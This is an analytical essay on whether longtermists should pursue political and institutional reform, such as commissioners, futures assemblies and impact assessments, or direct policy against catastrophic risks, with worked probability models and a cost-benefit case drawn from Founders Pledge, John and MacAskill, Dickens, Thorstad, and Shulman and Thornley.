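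A democratic reform can be defined as one that changes how citizens decide who forms a government or how they influence it, and an institutional reform as one that systematically changes how public bodies function. Reforms can also be divided into general ones, which may affect the distant future but have other main purposes, and future-focused ones, which are designed specifically to improve it.

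| | Democratic | Institutional |
|---|---|---|
| General | New voting systems, limits on campaign donations, citizens' assemblies | Prediction markets and better forecasting in government |
| Future-focused | Extra weight for younger voters, a legislative chamber for future generations | An ombudsman for future generations, methods for assessing how policies affect them |

Voting reform is general and democratic, while a commissioner and an impact assessment are future-focused and institutional. A risk register would probably count as an institutional reform too. The DNA-screening rule does not belong in the table because it regulates companies and does not change the political system.

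Founders Pledge expects most of these reforms to improve outcomes by improving policy or decisions. It expects the impact assessment, for example, to make legislators consider future generations and so look harder at bills on emerging technologies, which would improve policy on those technologies and reduce existential risk.

Their causal chain for voting reform is vaguer. In it, candidates need wider support to win, so politicians have more reason to do what a larger share of citizens want, policy generally improves, and the world's trajectory improves as a result. The chain does not include existential risk. The investigators call all their chains "illustrative and speculative".

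The reply to Ord is that education and economic growth receive vast sums, while the investigators found practically no philanthropic money for future-focused reform. They put the relevant grants from Longview at under $5 million, with 60% confidence. General reform had more support, but they thought the total was under $100 million a year. The largest funder they found, the Hewlett Foundation, gave $22 million in 2019. This difference makes sense because people who would benefit from a fairer voting system can campaign for it now, while most of those who would benefit from a commissioner for future generations haven't been born.

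The reply is fair, but the evidence behind it is thin. The investigators spent about two hours on the funding data and weren't sure whether to include the salaries of academics who study reform. Donors may also avoid a problem because they can't see how to make progress on it, and the investigators thought that more than half of reform attempts fail. They suspected that most big funders had never examined this problem. That would be more encouraging than if the funders had examined it and turned it down, but a lack of other donors doesn't make a commissioner more likely to prevent a pandemic.

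The investigators' conclusions were tentative as of early 2021. They thought work on specific risks was probably a better way to reduce existential risk than democratic or institutional reform, but they had not modelled the comparison in detail. They also thought, with 68% confidence, that future-focused reforms were more important than general ones. They called this figure "a weird number" because it averaged one investigator's 60% and the other's 75%.

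They reasoned that a reform's value is roughly the number of paths by which it could do good, multiplied by the average value of a path. They were fairly sure that the average path was more valuable for future-focused reforms than for general ones. But they contradicted themselves on the number of paths, saying in one place that future-focused reforms might have more and in another that general reforms have more.

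One investigator saw only a 20% chance that democratic and institutional reform was the best area for the organisation to focus on, and had not yet found a future-focused reform that seemed likely to change government action much. The other wanted to fund research and small trials, partly because so many longtermist donors were already funding work against specific risks. The organisation's public summary includes both routes without ranking them. Its objectives include bringing expertise about existential risks into governments and giving politicians better incentives, for instance through commissioners or parliamentary committees for future generations.

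### A break-even example with invented numbers

A small calculation using invented probabilities helps show what the choice depends on. One unit of benefit is the reduction in risk from one good measure, such as an effective DNA-screening rule.

An organisation that takes the direct route has a 0.1 chance of getting the government to adopt the rule. If the government adopts it, officials have a 0.5 chance of implementing it properly. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of a unit.

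On the indirect route, the organisation has a 0.2 chance of getting a body for future generations created. Once created, the body has a 0.3 chance of taking up catastrophic risk. If it does, then each time the government faces a decision as important as the screening rule, there is a 0.1 chance that the body's advice leads the government to take a good measure it would otherwise not have taken. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006 of a unit per decision.

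For a single decision, the direct route gives 0.05 of a unit and the body gives 0.006, so the direct route is more than eight times as good. But the body can advise on many decisions, and after nine comparable ones it would overtake the direct route, with a total of 0.054.

Nine such decisions could take a long time to come up. Founders Pledge lists six countries that had created official institutions for future generations. Two of them had closed theirs, Israel after about five years and Hungary after about four. If one comparable decision came up each year, the indirect route would reach only 0.03 of a unit over the life of a body that lasted five years.

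In proportional terms, every probability matters equally, since doubling any of the three on the indirect route halves the number of decisions it needs. Adding the same amount to each one has quite different effects:

| Change to one probability | Decisions the indirect route needs to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| Government creates the body: 0.2 to 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Body takes up catastrophic risk: 0.3 to 0.4 | 6.3 |
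| Government follows the advice: 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Government adopts the direct rule: 0.1 to 0.2 | 16.7 |

The most important input on the indirect side is the probability that the government follows the advice, because it is the smallest of the three probabilities and has the most room to rise. Campaigners might therefore do better to ask for a weaker-sounding body whose recommendations ministers must answer in public than for a grand one they can ignore. This probability is also easy to overestimate, because an adviser can seem influential by recommending what ministers were going to do anyway. On the direct side, a sudden political opening for the rule could easily double its chance of adoption, which would also double the number of decisions the body would need to match the direct route.

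The model uses averages, which don't show how often each route achieves nothing. There is only a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) that the government creates the body and the body takes up catastrophic risk, so the indirect route has at least a 94% chance of achieving nothing, however many decisions come up. With nine decisions, the indirect route has about a 3.7% chance of getting at least one to go the right way, compared with 5% for the direct campaign. A large donor with many grants can ignore this difference, but an organisation that needs a success to survive probably can't.

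The model also assumes that the two campaigns cost the same. Founders Pledge estimated that voting-reform campaigns cost roughly $2 million to $10 million and that small-scale advocacy for future generations could be far cheaper. If the indirect campaign cost a tenth as much as the direct one, a single comparable decision would justify it.

The case for future-focused reform may depend on when a danger arrives. A new body may take years to gain any influence, which is too late for a danger that arrives sooner. Founders Pledge sees a stronger case for such reform when dangers are further off, because people alive now would pay for protection that mainly benefits others. The investigators gave only 30% confidence to the view that governments need no extra push against an imminent danger because everyone wants to survive. They compared humanity to a skydiver who jumps with all their children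 and grandchildren strapped on. The skydiver should jump less often than someone risking only their own life, but may not.

A body for future generations could also do good unrelated to catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become locked in during this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. If so, advice on one such decision could be worth much more than one unit in the model. The model also leaves out harm, although a badly designed reform could do harm for years because political systems are hard to change back.

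Finally, the indirect route can help the direct one, but the calculation treats them as alternatives. Suppose a commissioner is already in office and their support would double the chance that the government adopts the screening rule, from 0.1 to 0.2. That support would add 0.05 of a unit, as much as the direct campaign was worth without it.

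## The argument for reforming political institutions first

Some longtermists see political reform as one of the best ways to protect humanity. They argue that governments neglect the future for reasons that better institutions could remove, and that good institutions could keep lowering risk long after any particular measure has lapsed. The second argument depends on how long an institution lasts. A body for future generations that closes after five years may well do less good than a direct campaign, but one that lasted for centuries would have plenty of time to do more.

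### Why governments neglect the future

Elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, their essay in the Longview collection, John and MacAskill attribute this to what politicians know, what they want, and the institutions they work in.

The effects of a policy become harder to foresee the further ahead they lie, so even a well-meaning minister has reason to give distant effects less weight. John and MacAskill call this discounting rational, though better forecasts would reduce it. They think people also make irrational mistakes. People react more strongly to a vivid danger than to a trend in a report, overestimate their ability to control risks, and judge by the recent past because they can observe it. When the new coronavirus appeared, for example, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of making a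 forecast from its own infectiousness and death rate.

Politicians' motives are a separate problem. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, which economists call pure time preference. They also favour themselves, their families and their communities, none of whom will be alive in the 23rd century.

Even a well-informed politician who cared about the future could fail to protect it, because elections reward quick, visible benefits. Official cost estimates often cover only a few years, so a government can defer costs to years the estimates leave out. The 24-hour news cycle pushes politicians to react instantly, and legislators vote on enormous bills before they have had time to discuss them properly. Governments also find it hard to bind their successors. Voters have little reason to pay into a pandemic fund if they expect the next government to spend it on something else.

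*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds a cause specific to extinction. People who might die can still invest for their children, but extinction would take the children too. If the annual risk of extinction were 1%, there would be only about a 60% chance that anyone would be alive in fifty years to benefit from an investment that pays off then. So a greater danger makes long-term investments less attractive, including those that would help prevent extinction. The paper concludes that societies need more farsighted institutions, but its examples are binding carbon prices, international coordination on AI safety, and enforced weapons treaties. These are closer to the direct route than to a commissioner for future generations.

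John and MacAskill's list of the causes of political short-termism is plausible, but it doesn't show how much harm short-termism does. Founders Pledge adopted the list without investigating it much further, and was unsure how much policy would change if a reform removed some of those causes.

### The four proposals

John and MacAskill want governments to set up research bodies that report publicly on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies. One precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995, before Congress abolished it. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. The survey is good evidence that legislators' staff will read such work, but not that Congress looked further ahead because of it.

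John and MacAskill would protect a new body from political pressure by letting it set its own agenda and perhaps by having professional associations choose its researchers. The law might also require legislators to read and respond to the body's reports, which should make its advice harder to ignore.

The posterity impact assessment extends the environmental assessments that many governments already require. It would apply to any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Legislators would have to research those effects and publish their findings, which the opposing party could use to attack the bill. The penalty for harm could be only embarrassment, or something stricter, such as an insurance premium that the bill's sponsors pay to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill would also let expected benefits offset expected damage, so sponsors have a reason to look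 for both.

John and MacAskill cite as a precedent a bill that Lord Bird introduced in the British House of Lords. It would require public bodies to assess how their proposals affect people at least 25 years ahead, or explain why no assessment is needed. John and MacAskill would go further by setting no time limit on the effects considered and not discounting later effects out of impatience. Even a 1% annual discount rate would make a death 500 years from now count for about 1/145 of a death today.

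A futures assembly would be a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens who advise the government on behalf of future generations. A lottery would choose the members, who would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They could summon experts and ideally would choose their own topics. Since they would never face an election or need to raise money, they would have less reason to favour quick results. Their advice would not be binding, but a government that ignored a representative group of its own citizens might look bad. Such advice can matter. The deliberations of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. But that question concerned people who could vote, and no government had tried a permanent futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote.

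The legislative house for future generations is much more ambitious. The lower house would look after people alive today, the upper house would look after all future people, and both would have to approve a bill. A lottery would again choose the upper house's members, and some places might go to experts. The upper house would agree on measurable long-term goals with an independent research body.

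Pensions for members of the house would depend on how things turned out decades later. One version ties the pension to whether the country met the goals. In another, future members decide what pensions their predecessors deserve, knowing that their own successors will judge them for this decision. In theory, this gives each house a reason to care about effects well beyond its members' lifetimes. But it works only if each house expects the next one to care about the long term too, because a house that expected short-sighted successors would do better to please them.

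Pensions of this kind would also be a weak incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a disastrous pandemic over thirty years is 1%, and a diligent house cuts it to 0.5%. Members who ignored the risk would still have a 99% chance of a full pension, compared with 99.5% for diligent members. The goals would have to be based on preparations, such as vaccine capacity, because the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence of who worked to prevent it.

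John and MacAskill admit that this proposal is speculative and want governments to start with the other three. They take the closure of the commissioners' offices in Israel and Hungary as a sign that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government.

### Whether longtermism suits institutions better than individuals

Even people who doubt that they personally owe much to the distant future might accept that governments do. Barrett and Schmidt argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022) that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals, partly because institutions have more effect. The US federal budget alone was about $6 trillion in 2022. Good institutions help with almost any large problem, and they tend to last and to shape the institutions that follow. New technology might make institutions last even longer,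 an alarming prospect in the case of a dictatorship with AI surveillance.

They also argue that institutions avoid some common objections to longtermism. One person can rarely change the outcome of a problem that needs collective action, but governments exist partly to organise such action. Many people think it fanatical to give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. A donor to AI safety may have only a tiny chance of making a difference, but a government's chance is much larger. Morality may also demand too much if it asks people to sacrifice their own projects and their families' interests for strangers in the far future. People worry less about demanding too much of a ministry, and they expect legislators to be impartial.

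This may well show that a government should care about the long term, but not that a small organisation should campaign to make it do so. Barrett and Schmidt themselves note that someone who tries to create a commissioner is again acting as an individual, perhaps with a tiny chance of success. The later version of their chapter, in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), says only that the case "may be" more robust. A footnote adds that the arguments are not meant to show that individual longtermists should focus on institutional change.

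The arguments also don't favour the indirect route in particular. Barrett and Schmidt distinguish targeted reforms from broad ones, and urgent reforms from patient ones that might take generations. Setting up a pandemic-preparedness agency now would be a targeted and urgent institutional reform. Barrett and Schmidt want research on every combination.

The later chapter also distinguishes "medium" longtermism, which looks ahead perhaps a few thousand years, from "full" longtermism, which looks ahead millions or billions. Institutions that represent future generations fit medium longtermism well because they could improve people's lives over that period even if they did nothing to prevent extinction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has less reason to care about that benefit.

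### Risk in later centuries

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, has made a more direct case for putting reform ahead of work on today's risks. It has three premises:

1. The risk of existential catastrophe over the long term matters more than the risk this century.
2. Most current work lowers risk only in the short term.
3. Reforming institutions to take account of the long term has a better chance of lowering risk permanently.

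For the first premise, Dickens imagines that humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction every century, and so can expect to last two centuries. Halving the risk to 25% doubles this to four centuries, and halving it again doubles it to eight. Each halving adds more time than the one before, so if risk is going to fall anyway, it may be better to reduce it later, when it is already low.

The second premise rests mostly on intuition, and Dickens gives it only about a 60% chance of being true. Nuclear disarmament treaties probably reduce the risk, but treaties break down over time, and Dickens expects most other measures to fade within decades. AI safety might be an exception, because an AI that shared human goals might protect us from all other risks.

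The third premise is that institutions with a lasting concern for the future would keep working on whatever risks arose. Dickens did not claim that John and MacAskill's particular proposals would achieve this.

Dickens labelled the whole thesis unlikely. Dickens thought it fairly probable (three in four) that effective altruists underrate long-term risk reduction, but gave only a one in three chance to each of two further claims: that extra work on long-term risk is more cost-effective than extra work on short-term risk, and that institutional reform is the best way to reduce long-term risk. The full argument needs both of these claims, so on these figures its probability is at most one in three.

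One reader objected that the first premise relies on an absurd assumption. If the risk stays at 50% per century, the chance of surviving a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, is about 1 in 10^3000, and nobody could reasonably be that sure of doom. Based on Ord's figures, the reader proposed a risk of one in six this century and one in six for all later centuries combined. Dickens accepted that these figures would favour working on present risk, but suggested that the answer could change if the risk were 10% now and 90% later. Dickens did not think this very likely either.

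Suppose all that matters is whether humanity survives both this century and everything after it. If the risk is one in six in each period, the chance of surviving both is 5/6 × 5/6, or about 69.4%. Cutting either risk by 1% of its size, from 16.67% to 16.5%, raises this chance by 0.14 percentage points, so with these figures the two cuts are equally valuable.

If the risk is 10% now and 90% later, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Cutting the present risk by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%, raises that chance to 9.01%. Cutting the later risk by the same proportion, from 90% to 89.1%, raises it to 9.81%. The gains are 0.01 and 0.81 percentage points, so cutting the later risk improves the chance of survival by 81 times as much.

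| Risk this century | Risk in all later centuries | Value of cutting later risk by 1% of its size (cutting present risk by 1% of its size = 1) | Value of cutting later risk by one percentage point (cutting present risk by one point = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/20 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 81 | 9 |

Much of the factor of 81 comes from comparing proportional cuts, because 1% of a 90% risk is nine times as large as 1% of a 10% risk. If each cut is one percentage point instead, the factor falls from 81 to 9.

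How the later risk arises also matters. A total risk of 90% could come from ten centuries with a risk of about 21% each. An institution that cut each century's risk by 1% would reduce the total only from 90% to about 89.7%, and would be worth about 24 times as much as a 1% cut in the present risk.

All these comparisons assume that a 1% cut in present risk costs the same as a 1% cut in later risk. If the risk is 10% now and 90% later, work on present risk is the better buy when the later cut costs more than 81 times as much. If the risk is one in six in each period, work on present risk is the better buy when the later cut costs any more than the present one. Nobody knows what it costs to reduce the risk of extinction in the year 2500, but it is hard to believe that it costs the same as reducing the risk now, when we can at least see some of the dangers.

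In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar model to question the value of both kinds of work. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, however high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but humanity's expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

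If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century forever adds only five-ninths of a century of human life. That is more than five times the gain from making the same cut in one century only, so Dickens is right that lasting reductions are better than temporary ones in this model. But even an institution that removed all risk for three centuries would add only three centuries. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today will have descendants millions of years from now.

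Present work is far more valuable if we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end soon. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then 0.1% for ever. On Thorstad's figures, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 16 centuries. An institution that made the same cut in both dangerous centuries would be worth about 32. But if it took a hundred years to gain influence, it would miss half of the dangerous period and lose its advantage over the single cut. A time of perils is therefore a reason to act quickly, whether through institutions or direct work.

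Reform might itself end the dangerous period. Thorstad accepts that assemblies and commissioners can make governments more patient, but doubts they can do so on anything like the necessary scale. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

### Whether interest groups would capture the new bodies

John and MacAskill blame short-termism largely on politicians' incentives, but the people in the institutions they propose would have incentives too. The physicist Jess Riedel asked what would stop interest groups from taking over the research bodies, and why governments shouldn't just fund academics. John answered that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, and need a few trusted, non-partisan groups to digest it. To prevent a takeover, professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and the leadership could change often.

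This would help against oil companies and political parties, but less against the professions themselves. An association of virologists, for instance, might choose excellent researchers who all share its view on how strictly governments should regulate virology. Frequent changes of leadership would also leave a body with less of the experience it needs to judge long-term risks.

Riedel also doubted that citizens in a futures assembly would serve future people just because the law told them to. John conceded that the assembly has no strong mechanism to make its members care more. It would only remove obstacles, such as elections and party loyalty, that keep people from acting on the concern most of them already have. Most members would also live for decades after their term, which gives them a longer horizon than a minister has. Their own interests would lead them to care about a pandemic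 in 2050 but not one in 2250.

John found it hardest to answer the objection that people could use impact assessments to obstruct projects. Opponents of building projects have often used environmental assessments to delay construction for reasons unrelated to the environment. A posterity assessment would be even harder to prove wrong, since its predictions might concern the 22nd century. An opponent of a new vaccine factory, for example, could demand a study of its effects over 200 years. John suggested that an independent research body could write the assessments, but remained unsure how to prevent such obstruction. These delays matter a good deal in catastrophic-risk policy, where a government may need to build things quickly.

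### Whether lasting institutions are democratic

Gregory and Maheshwari think that Schmidt and Barrett want institutions to do two incompatible things, optimise for the very long term and stay democratic. They argue that serious institutional longtermism requires five things: institutions that voters can't abolish, decisions that later majorities can't reverse, authority for experts, protection from public pressure, and priority for future people when their interests conflict with ours. One of their examples is a constitutional rule under which only a 90% supermajority could change AI safety protocols.

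Each requirement removes something that makes a government democratic. Officials no longer have to seek re-election to stay in power, and citizens in 2075 can't undo what citizens decided in 2025. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that the stakes might justify this, but want longtermists to admit what they would be giving up.

A commenter replied that longtermism doesn't require these things, though a single-minded longtermist might like to have them. A policy that a simple majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. Animal-welfare campaigners would also love laws that nobody could repeal, but no one thinks this makes their cause incompatible with democracy. A country could spend a tenth of its budget on the long term and decide everything else in the usual way. The commenter added that longtermists should want to leave important decisions to future people, who will probably know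 more.

The reply works well for most of what John and MacAskill propose. Their research bodies, impact assessments and futures assemblies would inform or embarrass elected politicians but could not overrule them. A legislative house for future generations is different because it could block any bill, and no voter could remove its members.

The reply doesn't easily defend Dickens's argument, which depends on institutions lasting. An advisory body that any new government can close is compatible with democracy, but it may not last long enough to reduce later risk. Constitutional entrenchment could make it last, but then the democratic objection applies. Entrenchment is also risky on longtermists' own terms, since the founders might make a mistake that later generations can't fix. Continued voter support could make a body last without raising the democratic objection, but campaigners can't guarantee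 that support through legislation.

Barrett and Schmidt acknowledge that present citizens may vote against long-term priorities, and that many longtermist policies might therefore lack legitimacy. They also discuss the idea that existential risk is a permanent emergency that entitles governments to extra powers, and warn that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists because it invites abuse. In the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, democracies did better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that longtermists should be reluctant to give up democracy in the hope of more far-sighted government.

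Special institutions for future generations can keep working after the political will that created them fades. A government that cares about pandemics for two years after an outbreak can create a body that is still working on them ten years later. Some people doubt that such institutions serve any purpose in a democracy, because politicians will act without them if voters care about future generations and will never create them if voters don't. In a discussion of *representing future generations in the political process*, a defender of reform replies that the same argument would apply to votes for women or laws against discrimination. The comparison is imperfect, since women could march and go on strike for the vote and future people can't.

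### How often reform succeeds

Founders Pledge was 90% confident that fewer than half of attempts at democratic and institutional reform succeed, and 50% confident that no more than a fifth do. These estimates are impressions, because its investigators found no comprehensive analysis of past attempts. They looked mainly at changes to voting systems. They suspected that institutional reforms succeed more often, since new governments routinely create and merge departments, but that many of these changes achieve little.

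The people with the power to change a system are usually those who won under it. Canada's Liberals promised to replace the country's voting system, won the 2015 election under the old one, and then dropped the promise, saying that Canadians did not agree on an alternative. Reformers also disagree among themselves. In the United States, two organisations that dislike the present voting system promote different replacements and compete with each other. Campaigners for future generations could easily end up competing too, with some wanting a commissioner and others an assembly or an impact assessment.

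A low success rate sharply reduces the advantage that Dickens's example gives to reform. Suppose that reform succeeds one time in five, and that one successful reform in ten lasts long enough to affect later centuries (the second figure is invented). The factor of 81 shrinks to about 1.6. If the reform only reduces each century's risk, the factor of 24 shrinks to about 0.5, which makes work on present risk the better option. This comparison somewhat understates the case for reform, because campaigns against specific dangers often fail too.

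Cheap attempts at reform may still be worthwhile. Founders Pledge thought that reform with even a 0.1% chance of a positive long-term influence was likely to be cost-effective, though it could not say whether other longtermist work was better. It was also 70% confident that donors should focus on learning which reforms work before trying to make any permanent.

The investigators compared waiting for a better reform to investing. A sum invested ten years from now at 4.5% a year overtakes the same sum invested today at 4% after 92 years. Similarly, a slightly better reform can do more good in the long run even if it comes ten years later. But the comparison assumes that the benefits of a reform compound like interest, and that both the reform and humanity last that long. Anyone who expects the worst dangers within the next few decades has a good reason not to wait.

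## Whether catastrophic-risk policy needs an appeal to future generations

An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war in the 2030s would kill people who can vote now, so ordinary self-interest seems a good enough reason to prevent one. This challenges the case for political reform, which assumes that governments neglect catastrophic risks because they neglect the future. A campaigner who brings up people in the year 3000 may only start an argument about philosophy, because longtermism has fierce critics, including Crary, while hardly anyone opposes preventing a pandemic.

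If self-interest is enough, an organisation that wants stricter laboratory rules can do without the language of the future-generations movement, and perhaps without the movement too.

### A cost-benefit calculation

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley quantify this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They assess whether the US government should fund a package of measures, using the method it already applies to road-safety rules. The package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, AI safety research, and steps to make nuclear war less likely, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. It also includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater.

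Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They mostly use Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

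Shulman and Thornley also need a value for a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, about $7 million.

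| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of the package over ten years | About $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion |
| Assumed cut in the risk of global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (× 5/9) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved (× 330 million) | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

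The package is therefore worth about 1.6 times what it costs. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life it saves, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, is more than the cost. Most of the assumptions are cautious. For example, the benefits are discounted as if all the money were spent at the start of the decade and all the benefits arrived at the end. The benefits come to over 20 times the cost if the package cuts risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

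The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by appealing to intuition, asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious assumptions, though, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it has to remove only a thirtieth of the decade's risk. If Ord's figures are ten times too high, it would have to remove about a third, which is a lot to expect.

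Measures against pandemics make up about $300 billion of the package's $320 billion, although more than half of the assumed risk comes from AI. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument about pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. This is probably the most convincing part of their case, because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented.

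### The limited role of longtermism

Shulman and Thornley also think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, governments should accept almost any burden now to reduce existential risk even slightly. They might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to afford this. Voters would soon remove a government that tried these policies.

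They want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and no others. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, because the best measures pass the test and leave less risk for the others to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and the observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

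The example shows why returns should diminish, but not how fast. "Almost as much" is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, and they don't estimate the difference. The two policies would also lead to different priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A government focused on the deaths of living people would therefore give nuclear war more priority, relative to AI, than a longtermist government would.

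Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley leave longtermism the role of persuading people to pay for things that hardly benefit the living. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the analysis can also include what citizens would pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

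Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to increase that $5 through argument, but shouldn't lobby, even in private, for anything beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. Others may fear that longtermists with political power would sacrifice the present to the future, and a credible promise not to do so would make cooperation easier.

People can have a good selfish reason to want a policy without anybody campaigning for it. If self-interest were enough, governments would presumably have adopted the package already. Shulman and Thornley point out that a campaigner bears much of the burden of making the world safer but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, while politicians have little to gain. Somebody has to campaign for other people's sake, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are well suited to it.

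It is also harder to justify reducing existential risk to donors than to governments without appealing to future generations. *Essays on Longtermism*, the academic collection that includes Shulman and Thornley's chapter, prompted a post called *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, which argues that existential risk is a top priority with or without longtermism. Thornley disagreed in the comments. The more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations puts the cost of saving a living person by reducing existential risk at about $9,000, enough to save about two people by preventing malaria. Another commenter supposed that $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, would cut existential risk by one percentage point, and calculated a cost of $325 per life. The two figures differ so much because nobody knows how much the money would reduce the risk.

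Saving a life for $9,000 is a bargain for a government that values lives at $7 million, but not for a donor who could fund malaria prevention instead. So a small organisation may need donors who care about future people, even if it never mentions future people to ministers.

### Jumping alone and jumping with descendants

People alive today may spend too little on prevention even if they look after their own interests perfectly. Founders Pledge uses a comparison with a skydiver to explain why.

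Suppose that each jump carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and that the skydiver enjoys jumping enough to accept a risk of 1 in 50,000. Jumping alone is reasonable. But if nine children and grandchildren are strapped to the skydiver without having a say, the same jump puts ten lives at risk. That is as bad as a 1-in-10,000 risk to one person, which is five times the risk the skydiver would accept for the enjoyment. The skydiver should stay on the ground if they count all ten lives, but will still jump if they count only their own.

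Founders Pledge suspects that governments, and people in general, mostly consider only the risk to themselves. Extinction has a negative externality, because the people who take the risk don't bear all of the harm. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only the harm to the present generation, and it suggests that governments take too much risk even by that standard. Governments could therefore spend far more on preventing catastrophes out of self-interest alone, though still less than their descendants would want.

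The comparison favors longtermists a little too much, because the skydiver's children already exist, while most of humanity's descendants have not been born. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people to the world would say that those descendants lose nothing if they are never born.

Different generations have roughly the same interests when a danger is imminent, but their interests conflict when it is distant and preventing it requires early sacrifices. Founders Pledge gives climate change as an example of such a conflict, and AI would be another if its risk stayed very low for a decade and then rose.

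By Shulman and Thornley's method, the self-interested case for reducing risk weakens quickly as the benefit moves further into the future. They value a 0.1-point cut in risk at the end of this decade at $646 billion. The same cut a hundred years from now would be worth about $66 billion today at a 3% discount rate and only $1.5 billion at 7%. Nearly everyone it would save has not yet been born. A government would have to care about those people for their own sake to spend $400 billion on it, so an appeal to future generations is hard to avoid in this case.

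### Alexander, Zabel and MacAskill

Even when the interests of all generations coincide, advocates have to decide which reason to give first. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (April 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that effective altruists were making their case harder to accept by opening with the moral importance of people in the year 30,000, when they believed that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within a few decades. He wanted philosophers who are longtermists to be open about it, but preferred to talk to everybody else about existential risk, so that any disagreement would be about whether the danger is real.

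Alexander also thought the two views rarely lead to different actions. To construct a case where they do, he had to imagine a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he assumed this to make the math work.

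Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, made a similar case about recruitment. Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, on expanding the longtermist part of effective altruism. She worried that the movement was losing capable people who found longtermism too abstract or too utilitarian, and that the word "longtermism" suggested distant problems when the danger might be close. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to the cause. In her view, they would hardly choose a theory about the distant future as the best way to start interesting others in an imminent danger.

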